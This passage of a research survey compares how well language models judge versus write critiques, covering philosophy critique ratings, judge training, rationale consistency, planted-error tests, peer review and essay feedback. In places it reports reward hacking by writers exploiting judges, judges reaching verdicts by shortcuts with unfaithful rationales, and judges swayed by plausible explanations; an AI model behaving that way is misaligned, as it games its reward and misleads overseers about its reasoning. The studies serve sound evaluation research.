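A model can also get a low writing score because the position it critiques is sound. No honest critique can refute a sound position, so even an ideal critic would get a low overall rating. A writing test therefore needs human experts' critiques of the same positions, written under the same conditions, to compare against.

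### Scoring a new critique

Cooper and colleagues use a second model to grade new critiques, with existing expert ratings as a guide. Suppose a model writes a new critique of the Dahlia argument. The grader sees the rubric, the argument, the critique that experts rated near 0 and the one they rated near 1. If the new critique repeats the mistake about the first premise, the grader has an example showing that experts reject it. The grader also has an example of a critique that finds the hidden moral claim in the second premise, in case the new one does the same.

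The rated examples thus partly substitute for the answer key that a factual question would have. They help less when the new critique raises an objection that no earlier critic thought of, because then they show only how strict the experts are. They also help less when a position has only one rated critique, or only bad ones, which was common in the first version.

The grader's ratings must also not be too high or too low overall. Adding 0.3 to every rating doesn't lower a grader's score on a ranking test, but in a writing test it would make every writer look better than it is.

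Cooper and colleagues hope to add a writing score to the index, but nobody appears to have published LMCA writing scores yet. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, September 2026) used LMCA to test how training models to avoid risk affected their conceptual reasoning, but again as a rating test.

Outside LMCA, there is still little evidence on philosophical writing. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, reports that philosophy journals receive many AI-generated papers of dubious quality. The quality of these papers may reflect the people who submit them more than what models can write with good instructions.

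### Claude Opus 4.5 as both critic and judge

*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) had the same model write and judge counterexamples, a short form of philosophical criticism. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a definition and wrote a counterexample to it. Another copy revised the definition, and the process repeated for ten rounds. A third copy judged whether each counterexample was valid.

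One counterexample to the definition "A game is an activity done for fun" was a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. Opus and all five human raters accepted it, since poker is still a game. Another counterexample was children's make-believe without fixed rules. Opus accepted it, but four of the five people rejected it because they didn't consider such play a game.

The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students each judged all 60 counterexamples, giving 300 human verdicts. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%.

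| Opus's verdict on the counterexample | Human verdicts | Human verdicts that accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 180 | 84 (47%) |
| Invalid | 120 | 12 (10%) |

Keeping only the counterexamples that Opus accepted would raise the share of favourable human verdicts from 32% to 47%. This is a generation-verification gap of 15 percentage points, as Song and colleagues define it. Opus could thus recognise some of its own bad counterexamples, but it also approved many that most people would reject.

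Opus agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with each person ranged from 0.23 to 0.46, while agreement between pairs of people ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. But no people wrote counterexamples under the same conditions, so the experiment can't show whether Opus was closer to human level at judging than at writing.

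The writing task may also have been unfair in later rounds, because Opus had to produce a counterexample even if the definition no longer had a clear flaw. Opus judged 69% of its own first counterexamples valid, but only 17% to 30% of those from the sixth round on. Better definitions may explain part of this fall, though probably not all of it. In longer chains that mixed three other models, the rated accuracy of the definitions stopped rising after two rounds, while their average length grew from 11 words to 95.

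### Training a judge on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to improve ratings by training the open model Qwen 3.6-27B on LMCA. The dataset has many ratings but few written explanations, and experts would need much longer to write an exemplary explanation for each critique than to rate it. The researchers therefore trained the model to give its one-digit rating directly.

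For each critique, the training target was a bell-shaped spread of probabilities around the expert's rating. If that rating corresponds to a 7, training penalizes an answer of 6 slightly and an answer of 1 heavily. The spread also prevents the model from giving a middling rating by putting half its probability on 0 and half on the maximum, which would work if only the average counted.

The researchers divided the data into training and test critiques in five ways, and the trained models beat the original in all five. They closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers trained these models for three passes through the training data. For one of the five divisions, they later trained a model for longer, on only 262 critiques.

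| Weighted pairwise error on test critiques | English | Mandarin translation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| Three passes through the data | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| Twelve passes through the data | 0.053 | 0.055 |

Training on a few hundred expert ratings thus roughly halved the model's error. The training probably taught the model to use knowledge it already had and to apply the experts' standards, since so few ratings are unlikely to teach a model philosophy from scratch. The judge's developers conclude that models are "pretty under-elicited" on conceptual reasoning, which means that ordinary prompts don't bring out all they can do.

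Most of the improvement came from bad critiques. In one test set, the researchers looked at the critiques that experts had rated 0.1 or lower.

| Critiques rated 0.1 or lower by experts | Number | Original model's average rating | Rated 0.9 or higher by original model | Rated 0.9 or higher by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

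The original model rated bad critiques of both kinds too highly, but it gave very high ratings to the model-written ones about three times as often. It may have rated fluent, confident writing highly even when the argument was poor. Another possible explanation is that some of the model-written critiques were included in the dataset because LLM judges had overrated them. The researchers consider that effect fairly weak here because nobody had chosen the critiques to fool this particular model.

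### Can style explain the rating scores?

If good and bad critiques differ in style, a judge can score well without following the arguments. Suppose a position has one human-written critique rated 0.8 and two model-written ones rated 0.3 and 0.1. A judge that always prefers human-written text and rates the two model-written ones equally has a weighted pairwise error of 0.03, while random ratings would average 0.23. Cooper and colleagues warn that their dataset allows such shortcuts.

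However, style doesn't explain untrained Qwen's ratings well. It rated bad critiques by models higher than equally bad ones by people, so any influence of style would probably have lowered its score. Reliance on style is a greater concern for the trained judge, which could have learned from the expert ratings that model-written critiques are usually bad.

The developers tested this by rewriting the critiques. Both the original and the trained model gave the rewritten versions almost the same ratings as before, and the trained model kept its advantage. The results were weaker at first in Mandarin, where the trained model did worse than the original in two of the five divisions. But the longer training shown above produced a large improvement in Mandarin too.

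These tests make it unlikely that the trained judge relies on particular words or phrases. But a rewritten critique still has the same objections in the same order, and models may tend to raise certain kinds of objections, such as generic ones. A judge could learn to score those lower without checking whether they succeed against the position they target. Testing the judge on pairs in which models wrote both critiques, or people wrote both, would show how much it depends on telling model-written critiques from human-written ones.

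Style may also have affected the experts' ratings. They could often tell when a model had written a critique, and they may have read it less charitably if they expected model-written text to be poor. That would make the models look worse at writing and raise the scores of judges with the same bias.

### Unequal work on rating and writing

Models may also seem better at rating critiques than at writing them because researchers have put more effort into getting them to rate well. When the LMCA team first offered the dataset to others, it had worked extensively on prompts for rating but had only just started on prompts for writing. Better prompts for writing could therefore reduce some of the apparent gap.

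The rating scores published in 2025 came from a simple prompt with a short description of the scale and no examples, so prompt engineering can't have raised them. But the prompt did describe what a good critique has to do. A fair writing test would give the writer the same information, along with examples of critiques that experts had rated highly. It would also let the writer produce several drafts and choose among them, since a judge's rating is often an average of several attempts.

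Judges are also easier to train than writers. A few hundred expert scores were enough to improve the Qwen judge, but training a writer the same way would require a few hundred excellent critiques, which take much longer to produce. The developers suggest using such a judge as a reward model to train writers instead. They expect a major challenge to be reward hacking, in which the writer learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of arguing better. For example, a judge that rated the Dahlia critique as Opus 4 did would reward a writer for making the same mistake.

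## Correct verdicts with wrong or missing reasons

Many judge models write out their reasons, called a rationale, before giving a verdict. Researchers can grade the rationale and the verdict separately for the same text, which is the closest thing to a paired test of judging and critiquing.

A rationale is easier to write than a full critique because it is usually just a short list or a few sentences, and because most judges in these studies compare two responses and can use each one to notice what the other lacks. A model that gives poor reasons even with these advantages would probably also struggle to critique a single text, but it may take more than good reasons to write a strong critique.

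### Comparing a judge's reasons with a human list

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a test based on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human experts compared two responses to a prompt and explained their preferences. GPT-5 split the explanations into points, each about a specific fault. The test contains 1,000 comparisons, with three to seven points each and an average of 4.4.

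The judge lists its five most important reasons and then chooses a response. A second model, the matcher, scores from 0 to 1 how fully each human point appears in the judge's list. A vague remark, such as that a response is illogical without saying where, scores 0. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human point, so a broad complaint can't cover several. A program finds the pairing with the highest total, and the score for one comparison is:

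score = total of the matched scores / number of human points

Rationale consistency is the average of these scores. In one comparison, the experts faulted a story for giving a dragon the name of an existing character, straying from the prompt and barely describing the setting. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the same response as the experts, but its list mentioned the dragon only in passing. It scored 0.25 for the first point and 0 for the others, an average of about 0.08. A version of DeepSeek-R1 chose the same response, named all three faults and scored 1.

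In another comparison, a user had asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress and a "count limit 100". The experts preferred response B and made four points:

- Response A never names the product.
- It uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements.
- It exceeds 100 characters.
- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

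OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 both chose B. The reasons o3-mini gave were B's emojis, its clear labels and a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters. None of these matched the four points on the human list. o3 matched three of the four by citing the missing name, the excessive length and B's omission. The human list is also open to dispute, because the user never said whether the limit applied to characters or words.

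### What a score of 0.4 means

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. o3-mini chose the experts' preferred response about as often as o3 did, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also matched Gemini 3 Pro on verdicts but scored much lower on reasons. The researchers call this pattern "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training while pursuing different goals, which they didn't test for.

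An expert would probably not score 1 on this test. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the points a second expert would find, and the lists can merge comments from three people. A judge that lists five reasons can also score at most 5/7 when the human list has seven points. The researchers told GPT-5 to keep only faults, so a judge that correctly explains the better response's strengths may get no credit.

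A valid fault also scores zero if no expert listed it. People and models can reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) compared several detectors that had to decide whether a human or an AI had written a text, and found that every pair agreed more on the verdict than on the evidence or the decisive factor. A score of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of a judge's reasons are wrong.

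The score is too generous in one respect, because it doesn't penalise false reasons. A judge that lists one matching fault and four imaginary ones scores as well as a judge that lists only the matching fault, even though an editor would find the first list much less useful.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores themselves, since all models are scored against the same human lists. The ranking stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.85) on 207 pairs of creative texts with different annotators. Replacing the matcher with a stronger model barely changed the scores. The two matchers could share a bias, but the matching alone is unlikely to explain the large difference between o3 and o3-mini.

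### Tests with planted errors

Researchers can avoid incomplete lists by planting an error themselves, as the CriticGPT experiments did with bugs. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o expanded correct answers into short explanations, then wrote a flawed version of each with one of four types of error: an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, an overclaim, or the omission of an essential condition. Seven judges chose between the two versions and gave their reasons in two to four sentences. When the verdict was right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked whether the reasons identified the planted error.

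Claude accepted 622 of 700 rationales, or 89%. A human annotator then reviewed all 78 rejected rationales and 42 of the accepted ones, overruling ten rejections and no acceptances. The annotator could see Claude's decisions, which may have increased the agreement.

The results varied more on 245 hard pairs, each of which at least one judge had got wrong. When Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right verdict, its reasons identified the error 44.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These percentages may come from very small samples, since they match 4 of 9 rationales for Flash and 5 of 6 for Pro. The 95% intervals are 11% to 78% for Flash and 50% to 100% for Pro, so the difference could be due to chance. Li and colleagues call this part of their study exploratory.

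Grading a judge's reasons only when its verdict is correct can also make a weak judge look better than it is. GPT-4o-mini scored 75.0% on reasons, close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 85.7%. But GPT-4o-mini chose the right answer in only about 27% of the hard pairs, so it got both the verdict and the reason right in about 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got both right in about 77%.

The 89% is compatible with Wang and colleagues' 0.4 because the two tests give credit differently. Li and colleagues give a judge full credit for naming one planted error, while Wang and colleagues give 0.25 for naming one of four faults. Naming the decisive fault is thus much easier for these models than covering everything experts would mention, and a full critique needs some of both.

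How well judges explain a fault also depends on which texts they are given. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice that an answer relies on an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. Given both standards, GPT-5.5 caught 46 of 48 such faults and gave the right reason for all 46. In a pilot where Gemini saw only the citation, it objected to all 24 faulty answers but gave the right reason for only 11. Even with both texts, Gemini objected to 22 of 48 correct answers, though never because it thought the standard was outdated. A test that counted any objection as a catch would not distinguish judges that identify the fault from judges that often object whether or not there is one.

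To avoid grading free text, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, generate pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant and plant one flaw in one turn of one conversation. A judge gets credit only if it correctly identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and which of seven types the flaw belongs to. With five turns, random guessing would succeed about once in 70 attempts. Weaker judges tended to give the same flaw type repeatedly. However, a less strict standard left the ranking of the 21 judges largely unchanged, so verdicts alone may be enough for choosing among judges. The test also measures only judging, because the judge doesn't have to describe the flaw in words.

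### How many correct verdicts are lucky

Some correct verdicts lack a good reason simply because the judge guessed. If a judge finds the decisive fault in a share p of the pairs and guesses on the rest, half of its guesses will be right, so:

share of correct verdicts that are lucky = (1 − p)/(1 + p)

*R-Align* (2026) reports figures that fit this model well. On one test set, a judge with 14 billion parameters chose the right response 76.3% of the time, but it also gave reasons that matched a reference in only 54.0% of all cases. About 29% of its correct verdicts therefore lacked matching reasons. A judge that found the fault in 52.6% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would also be right 76.3% of the time, and 31% of its correct verdicts would be lucky guesses.

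Guessing alone could therefore explain the whole difference, even if the judge never used shortcuts such as preferring the longer response. This simplified model leaves out cases where the judge finds the right fault but weighs it wrongly.

### Training judges to give the right reasons

A judge's reasons can get worse while its verdicts stay as accurate or improve, which guessing can't explain. Wang and colleagues found this when they trained Qwen models as judges with reinforcement learning. They rewarded one version only for correct verdicts. They also rewarded the other only when its verdict was correct, but the amount depended on how well its reasons matched the human list.

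This reward favours judges that put the matching reasons first. Suppose the human list has four points and the judge gives three reasons, of which the first and third match. The share of reasons that have matched so far is 1 after the first reason and 2/3 after the third. The reward is the sum of these shares divided by the four human points, (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If the second and third reasons match instead, it falls to (1/2 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.29.

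| Training | Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 | Rationale consistency on creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Rewards for verdicts only | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Rewards for verdicts and reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse on both tests. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, whereas rewarding reasons reduced it to less than 0.1%. A developer who trains a judge on verdicts and reports only its accuracy wouldn't notice that its reasons had become worse. But the benefit of rewarding reasons carried over poorly to creative writing, where rationale consistency ended only slightly above its starting level.

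The models that gave better reasons also gave better verdicts. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult knowledge and reasoning comparisons, the 14-billion-parameter model got 79.1% right when trained on both reasons and verdicts, and 70.0% when trained on verdicts alone. The 30-billion-parameter model got 82.0% and 75.7%, respectively. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors despite differences in style, training on both raised scores by 2 to 3 points.

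The researchers then used the larger judges as reward models to train a separate model to write. Before this training, the model scored 41% on the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, a benchmark on which an LLM judge compares answers. It reached 62% with the judge trained only on verdicts and 69% with the judge trained on both. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative prompts often contain requirements, such as word limits, that a judge trained only on verdicts checks less thoroughly. On other hard prompts, the scores were 19% and 21%, a difference that could be due to chance.

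Rewarding the judge only for its reasons failed, because it then gave verdicts that contradicted those reasons. A model can therefore learn to list the experts' points without using them to decide, and it can also learn to choose the right response without finding those points.

*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with a more structured judge. The judge lists the differences between two responses and marks which ones matter. It then turns those into criteria, compares the responses on each criterion and chooses a winner. The researchers trained the judge to imitate examples of this procedure, then used reinforcement learning with different rewards.

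| Training | Correct verdicts | Reference evidence found | Correct verdicts without matching evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 68.2% | 42.1% | 27.6% |
| Imitation | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Imitation, then rewards for verdicts only | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Imitation, then verdict and evidence rewards added together | 75.8% | 71.4% | 9.8% |
| Imitation, then verdict and evidence rewards multiplied | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

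Rewarding the judge only for its verdicts left accuracy almost unchanged but doubled how often it reached a correct verdict without matching evidence. Multiplying the verdict reward by the evidence reward worked best, because a wrong verdict then earned nothing, however plausible the commentary. The researchers also limited how many claims could earn credit, to discourage padding. Without the limit, the judge listed about eight differences per pair instead of three.

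The 79.6% isn't comparable with Wang and colleagues' 0.4. Chen and colleagues used comparisons on which human annotators agreed, but a Qwen model wrote the reference evidence. Other Qwen models wrote the training examples and matched the claims during training, and the judge was also a Qwen model. Some of the gain may therefore come from the judge learning how Qwen models describe differences. This is less likely to explain the decline under verdict-only rewards, because the judge had already learned the format before that stage.

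### Coherent reasons for wrong verdicts

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found in *PRIMEAPE* that it is hard for a reader without a reference list to spot a bad verdict by its reasons. Their dataset contains 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, a person judged which response was better, or whether they tied, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and explained each choice. Twelve judge models then did the same.

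The researchers tested whether the models' reasons fit their verdicts by using a program that infers which verdict a rationale supports. When a model's verdict disagreed with the human one, the program still matched 66% of the model's rationales to the model's verdict. People who read only the rationales matched 87% of them to the model's wrong verdict and only 2% to the human one.

This coherence is unsurprising, because the models wrote their reasons first and then continued from them to a verdict. But the reasons for wrong verdicts scored lower for how much of the human reasoning they covered, at 21 to 23 out of 100, compared with 36 to 39 for correct verdicts. A program computed these scores, and the researchers didn't check them against human ratings.

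"Wrong" here means only that the judge disagreed with one annotator. Naturalness in particular is partly a matter of taste, and judges often preferred one response where the annotator saw a tie, so some of the judges' coherent defences may be reasonable. The annotators may also have left out valid reasons, as Mikhailov and colleagues acknowledge.

Plausible reasons can also mislead other models, just as confident wording may have led judges to overrate weak philosophical critiques. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that handle both images and text. Adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer made them about 13 percentage points less likely to reject it. When a judge had called an answer definitely incorrect, it accepted the same answer more than a third of the time after an explanation was added, compared with 10% of the time after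 the addition of filler text that didn't support the answer. A model that grades rationales without a reference list or a known error may be misled in the same way.

### Whether the written reasons explain the verdict

A model's verdict may not depend on the reasons it writes. For example, it may choose the better response because it is longer, then give plausible reasons for the choice. It may also detect a fault but leave it out of its critique. In both cases, the verdict is correct but the reasons are poor. Better prompts or training might get the model to state a fault it has detected, but in the first case it has no sound objection to state. Only the second case involves the unused knowledge that the critique-discrimination gap is meant to measure.

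Grading the reasons can't separate the two cases, because the grader sees only what the model wrote. Comparing verdicts given with and without written reasons provides some evidence. If verdicts depended mostly on writing out reasons, asking for reasons should make them more accurate. Mikhailov and colleagues found no consistent benefit. When judges assessed all five criteria at once, asking for reasons raised their average score by 1.4 points, but the gain came mainly from three small models that often failed to give a readable verdict without reasons. Six of the other nine did worse. When judges assessed each criterion separately, asking for reasons lowered the average by 1.5 points. These models' verdicts seem to depend little on whether they write out their reasons.

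The training experiments suggest a closer connection between reasons and verdicts. Rewarding good reasons improved verdicts on JudgeBench by 6 to 9 points compared with rewarding verdicts alone. Wang and colleagues also found that judges trained on verdicts alone had replaced specific evidence with general praise and remarks about style, which suggests they were using shortcuts. But the reward for reasons also gave the model more detailed feedback on each example, so it could have improved the verdicts even if the model didn't use its written reasons to reach them.

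## Reviews of scientific papers and feedback on student essays

Several researchers usually review a paper before a scientific conference accepts it. Each scores the paper and writes a critique, so peer review combines a judging task and a writing task on the same text. Feedback on student essays resembles the critique, and it shows whether a model can identify what matters most in a draft.

### How closely model scores match human scores

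In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had three models review 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The conference had selected 100 of the papers for talks (oral papers), accepted 100 as posters and rejected 100. The three groups covered similar topics. The models could give a score of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, and the researchers compared the models' scores with the average score from each paper's human reviewers.

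| Reviewer | Median score, rejected | Median score, poster | Median score, oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average per paper) | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none distinguished oral papers from posters. Human reviewers used the whole scale, while no model gave a 0 or a 10. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored the oral papers lower than the human reviewers did. Gemini scored every group higher than the humans did. It gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8, which means "accept, good paper".

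This comparison favours the human reviewers. Their scores had helped decide which papers were chosen as oral papers, so they were almost bound to separate the groups. Papers with very high human scores are also more likely to have had generous reviewers, so a new human reviewer would probably have scored the oral papers lower too. Finally, averaging several reviews can produce scores such as 6.5, which a single reviewer can't give.

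Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, found much weaker scores with other models. They collected 50 ICLR 2026 submissions as the reviewers had seen them, before the authors made revisions. GPT-5 also rated the text of every review, including its own, from 1 to 7.

| Reviewer | Average score | Accepted minus rejected | Correlation with average human score | GPT-5's mark for the review text |
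|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.9 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 5.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 3.5 |
| Human reviewers | 4.3 | 1.53 | Not applicable | 3.5 |

The two open models gave almost every paper about an 8, so their scores were almost useless for telling which papers the conference had accepted. GPT-5 also scored papers too high, but its scores correlated with the human ones.

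A correlation of 0.62 is better than it looks, because the reviewers disagreed a lot. The standard deviation was 1.9 for individual human scores but only about 1.25 for the papers' average scores, so much of the variation came from reviewers disagreeing about the same paper. These figures imply that one reviewer's score would correlate at only about 0.3 with the average of the others, and that even an ideal judge would reach only about 0.7. These estimates are rough because there were only 50 papers, but they suggest that GPT-5 predicted the average human score better than a single reviewer would have.

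### Scores that another model inferred from the critiques

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) compares four reviewing systems on about 100 papers, half of them accepted, from each of three machine-learning conferences. The researchers' own system, Multi-Layered Review, uses Claude Sonnet 4 and reads each paper three times before it writes the final review. The other systems use OpenAI models. Because LLM-Review gives no score, the researchers had GPT-4.1 read the written part of every review and infer one. For the three systems that do give a score, we can therefore compare how well the score and the text each track human opinion. Each cell below gives the correlation with human scores, first for the system's own score and then for the inferred score.

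| System | NeurIPS 2024 | ICML 2025 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Layered Review | 0.43 / 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.43 | 0.66 / 0.59 |
| AI Reviewer | 0.45 / 0.33 | 0.37 / 0.44 | 0.46 / 0.54 |
| AgentReview | 0.07 / 0.17 | 0.13 / 0.01 | 0.39 / 0.20 |
| LLM-Review | None / 0.36 | None / 0.17 | None / −0.01 |

The results vary widely by system and conference. Scores inferred from LLM-Review's critiques tracked human scores moderately well at NeurIPS and not at all at ICLR. The systems' own scores were not consistently better than those inferred from their text, so there is no sign that the systems could judge a paper's quality better than their critiques showed. This evidence is limited because the text could include an overall recommendation, and GPT-4.1 may have relied on that instead of the objections.

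Among accepted papers alone, the inferred scores for Multi-Layered Review had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.12. This resembles the models' failure to separate oral papers from posters. But accepted papers differ less in quality, which lowers any correlation. Even the scores that GPT-4.1 inferred from human reviews of accepted ICLR papers correlated at only 0.16 with the scores those reviewers gave.

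### What models and people criticise

Model reviews are much longer than human ones. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5's ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words and the human ones 454. GPT-5 raised 52% of the weaknesses the human reviewers named, while a single human reviewer raised 27% of those named by the others. When the researchers counted only as many weaknesses per review as a typical person lists, GPT-5 did about as well as a human reviewer, so its advantage came mostly from listing more weaknesses.

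The long lists included important concerns as well as trivia. Across the ICLR papers and 31 papers from *Nature Communications*, GPT-5 raised 46% of the human reviewers' concerns that another model had classed as essential, 34% of those classed as recommended changes and 12% of the minor ones. Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Scout raised only 26% and 22% of the essential concerns. Llama also praised papers indiscriminately, with phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" in 47 of its 50 ICLR reviews.

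Models and people emphasise different faults. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted the weaknesses that reviewers identified in the 300 papers into 14 themes. Models and people both often criticised the experimental evidence, theory, writing and novelty. Models complained more often that a paper lacked comparisons with existing methods, while people asked more often about computing costs. Teo and colleagues found that their own system concentrated on whether the claims were valid, while people commented more on clarity and novelty.

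*Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) examined the difference on a larger scale. The researchers had Gemma3-27B, a fairly small open model, review 11,560 ICLR 2025 submissions, and compared its reviews with 46,748 human ones. They split all the reviews into single points and had Gemma classify them. They counted a weakness as high-order if it concerned a paper's concepts, contribution, significance or limits rather than its facts and procedures. Of the weaknesses human reviewers raised, 45% were high-order, compared with 38% of the model's. Human reviewers also asked more questions that pointed towards a specific improvement. The model more often gave explicit reasons for its criticisms and asked questions that connected several parts of a paper.

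These percentages describe the mix of points, not their number. The model listed about 13 weaknesses per review and a human reviewer about 7, so a model review contained roughly five high-order weaknesses and a human review roughly three. An author may therefore get more high-order criticisms from the model's review, but has to find them among a larger number of minor ones.

Asking for expert critiques changed how fully the criticisms were argued more than which weaknesses they addressed. On 600 papers, the researchers used a prompt that stressed importance, robustness and alternative explanations. The share of high-order weaknesses rose only from 38% to 41%. Each criticism was also scored for how fully it was argued, from 1 for a bare claim to 5 for one that deals with counterarguments. The average score rose from 1.77 to 2.96, compared with 1.58 for humans. The share of questions that guided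 revision fell from 36% to 31%, while the human share was 44%.

Gemma's classifications agreed only moderately with a human check of 300 points. A second model, Qwen3-32B, agreed better with people and reproduced most of the differences. The categories describe what kind of criticism a reviewer made, not whether it was correct. Larger models may produce a different mix of criticisms.

### Readers who preferred model reviews

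The strongest evidence that models can write good critiques comes from the AAAI-26 conference, where each of the 22,977 papers in the main track's full review phase received one clearly labelled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. A leading model, which could run code and search the web, examined each paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The reviews contained no scores.

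In 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and conference organisers rated AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors (by 0.67), raising points they had not considered (0.61) and thoroughness (0.48). They also found the AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues (0.38), contain technical errors (0.22) and make unhelpful suggestions (0.11). In written comments, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact.

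The survey was voluntary, and everyone knew which reviews came from the AI. Authors may also have resented human reviews that came with a low score, whereas an AI review couldn't recommend rejection. Authors did prefer the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and organisers did, but both groups preferred them. About 47% of reviewers and organisers agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI had changed their view of the paper.

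Biswas and colleagues also had a model plant 783 errors in published papers, one at a time, and checked whether the reviews identified them. Reviews written with a single prompt identified 43% of the errors, and those from the full system identified 64%. Much of the apparent weakness in writing critiques can therefore come from the prompt.

A single prompt caught 26% of the errors concerning a paper's significance. The stage devoted to significance caught 53%, but the final review named only 45%. When the system chose what to include in the review, it therefore left out some errors that it had already found and should have kept.

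Other systems caught far fewer errors. Teo and colleagues inserted 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 papers. One review by their system caught 28% of the contradictions, and 61% of those that contradicted a main claim. The three older systems caught 6% to 7% of the contradictions, even though two of them combined several reviews. Replacing LLM-Review's model with Claude Sonnet 4 and letting it read the whole paper raised its result from 6% to 16%, so both the model and the procedure mattered.

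Genuine errors were harder to find than inserted contradictions. On 211 papers that their authors had withdrawn, Multi-Layered Review named the stated error in 16% and raised a similar concern in 26%. Many of these papers came from mathematics and physics, for which the system was not designed. Inserted contradictions may also be easier to spot because they can interrupt the flow of the text. People who checked 50 of them found that about a third did not fit the surrounding passage.

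### Feedback on student essays

A teacher who comments on an essay has to choose what to leave out, because a student can fix only a limited number of problems at once. *FOXGLOVE* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose as teachers do. Fourteen writing instructors, two per essay, and four models commented on 69 argumentative essays by final-year high school students. Each commenter attached comments to particular sentences and then ranked the three most urgent comments.

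The instructors' comments covered 43% of an essay on average, while those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each covered more than 80%. The models wrote about five sentence-level comments per essay and the instructors about four, but the models' comments averaged 84 words and the instructors' 35. The instructors wrote at about an eighth-grade reading level and the models at about a college-graduate level. The instructors also asked almost four times as many questions per 100 words as the models.

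The models thus spread their comments more widely, but the study doesn't show that they misjudged what was most important. Models and instructors both devoted about 40% of their comments to the essay's claims. A model's comment and an instructor's comment covered some of the same text in 18% of pairs, compared with 17% for two instructors' comments. When two overlapping comments both had an urgency rank, the ranks matched in only 38.5% of cases, just above the 33% expected by chance. The 38.5% includes pairs of instructors, so it mainly shows that commenters in general disagree about what is urgent.

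Two other instructors rated 105 of the comments without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 1 to 5, sentence-level comments by models scored higher for specificity (3.80 against 1.96) and for how easily a student could act on them (3.61 against 2.21). The models led on every measure except tone. Much of their lead came from writing longer comments. After a statistical adjustment for length, it fell from 1.85 points to 0.45 for specificity and from 1.40 to 0.42 for actionability. No student revised an essay in this study, so it did not test whether longer comments are more useful or only look more thorough.

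The study's rules probably helped the models. Every comment had to address one of five parts of an argument, such as a claim or a rebuttal, so a model couldn't comment on spelling or sentence variety. Earlier studies that Liu and colleagues review found that models often focus on such surface corrections and can miss the most important problem in a draft. One of these studies, *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), explicitly included naming a story's biggest problem as one criterion for good feedback. Another, *From Sentence-Corrections to Deeper Dialogue* by Mah, Tan and colleagues (2025), found that expert teachers, unlike the models, commented at several levels and treated students as writers with choices to make.

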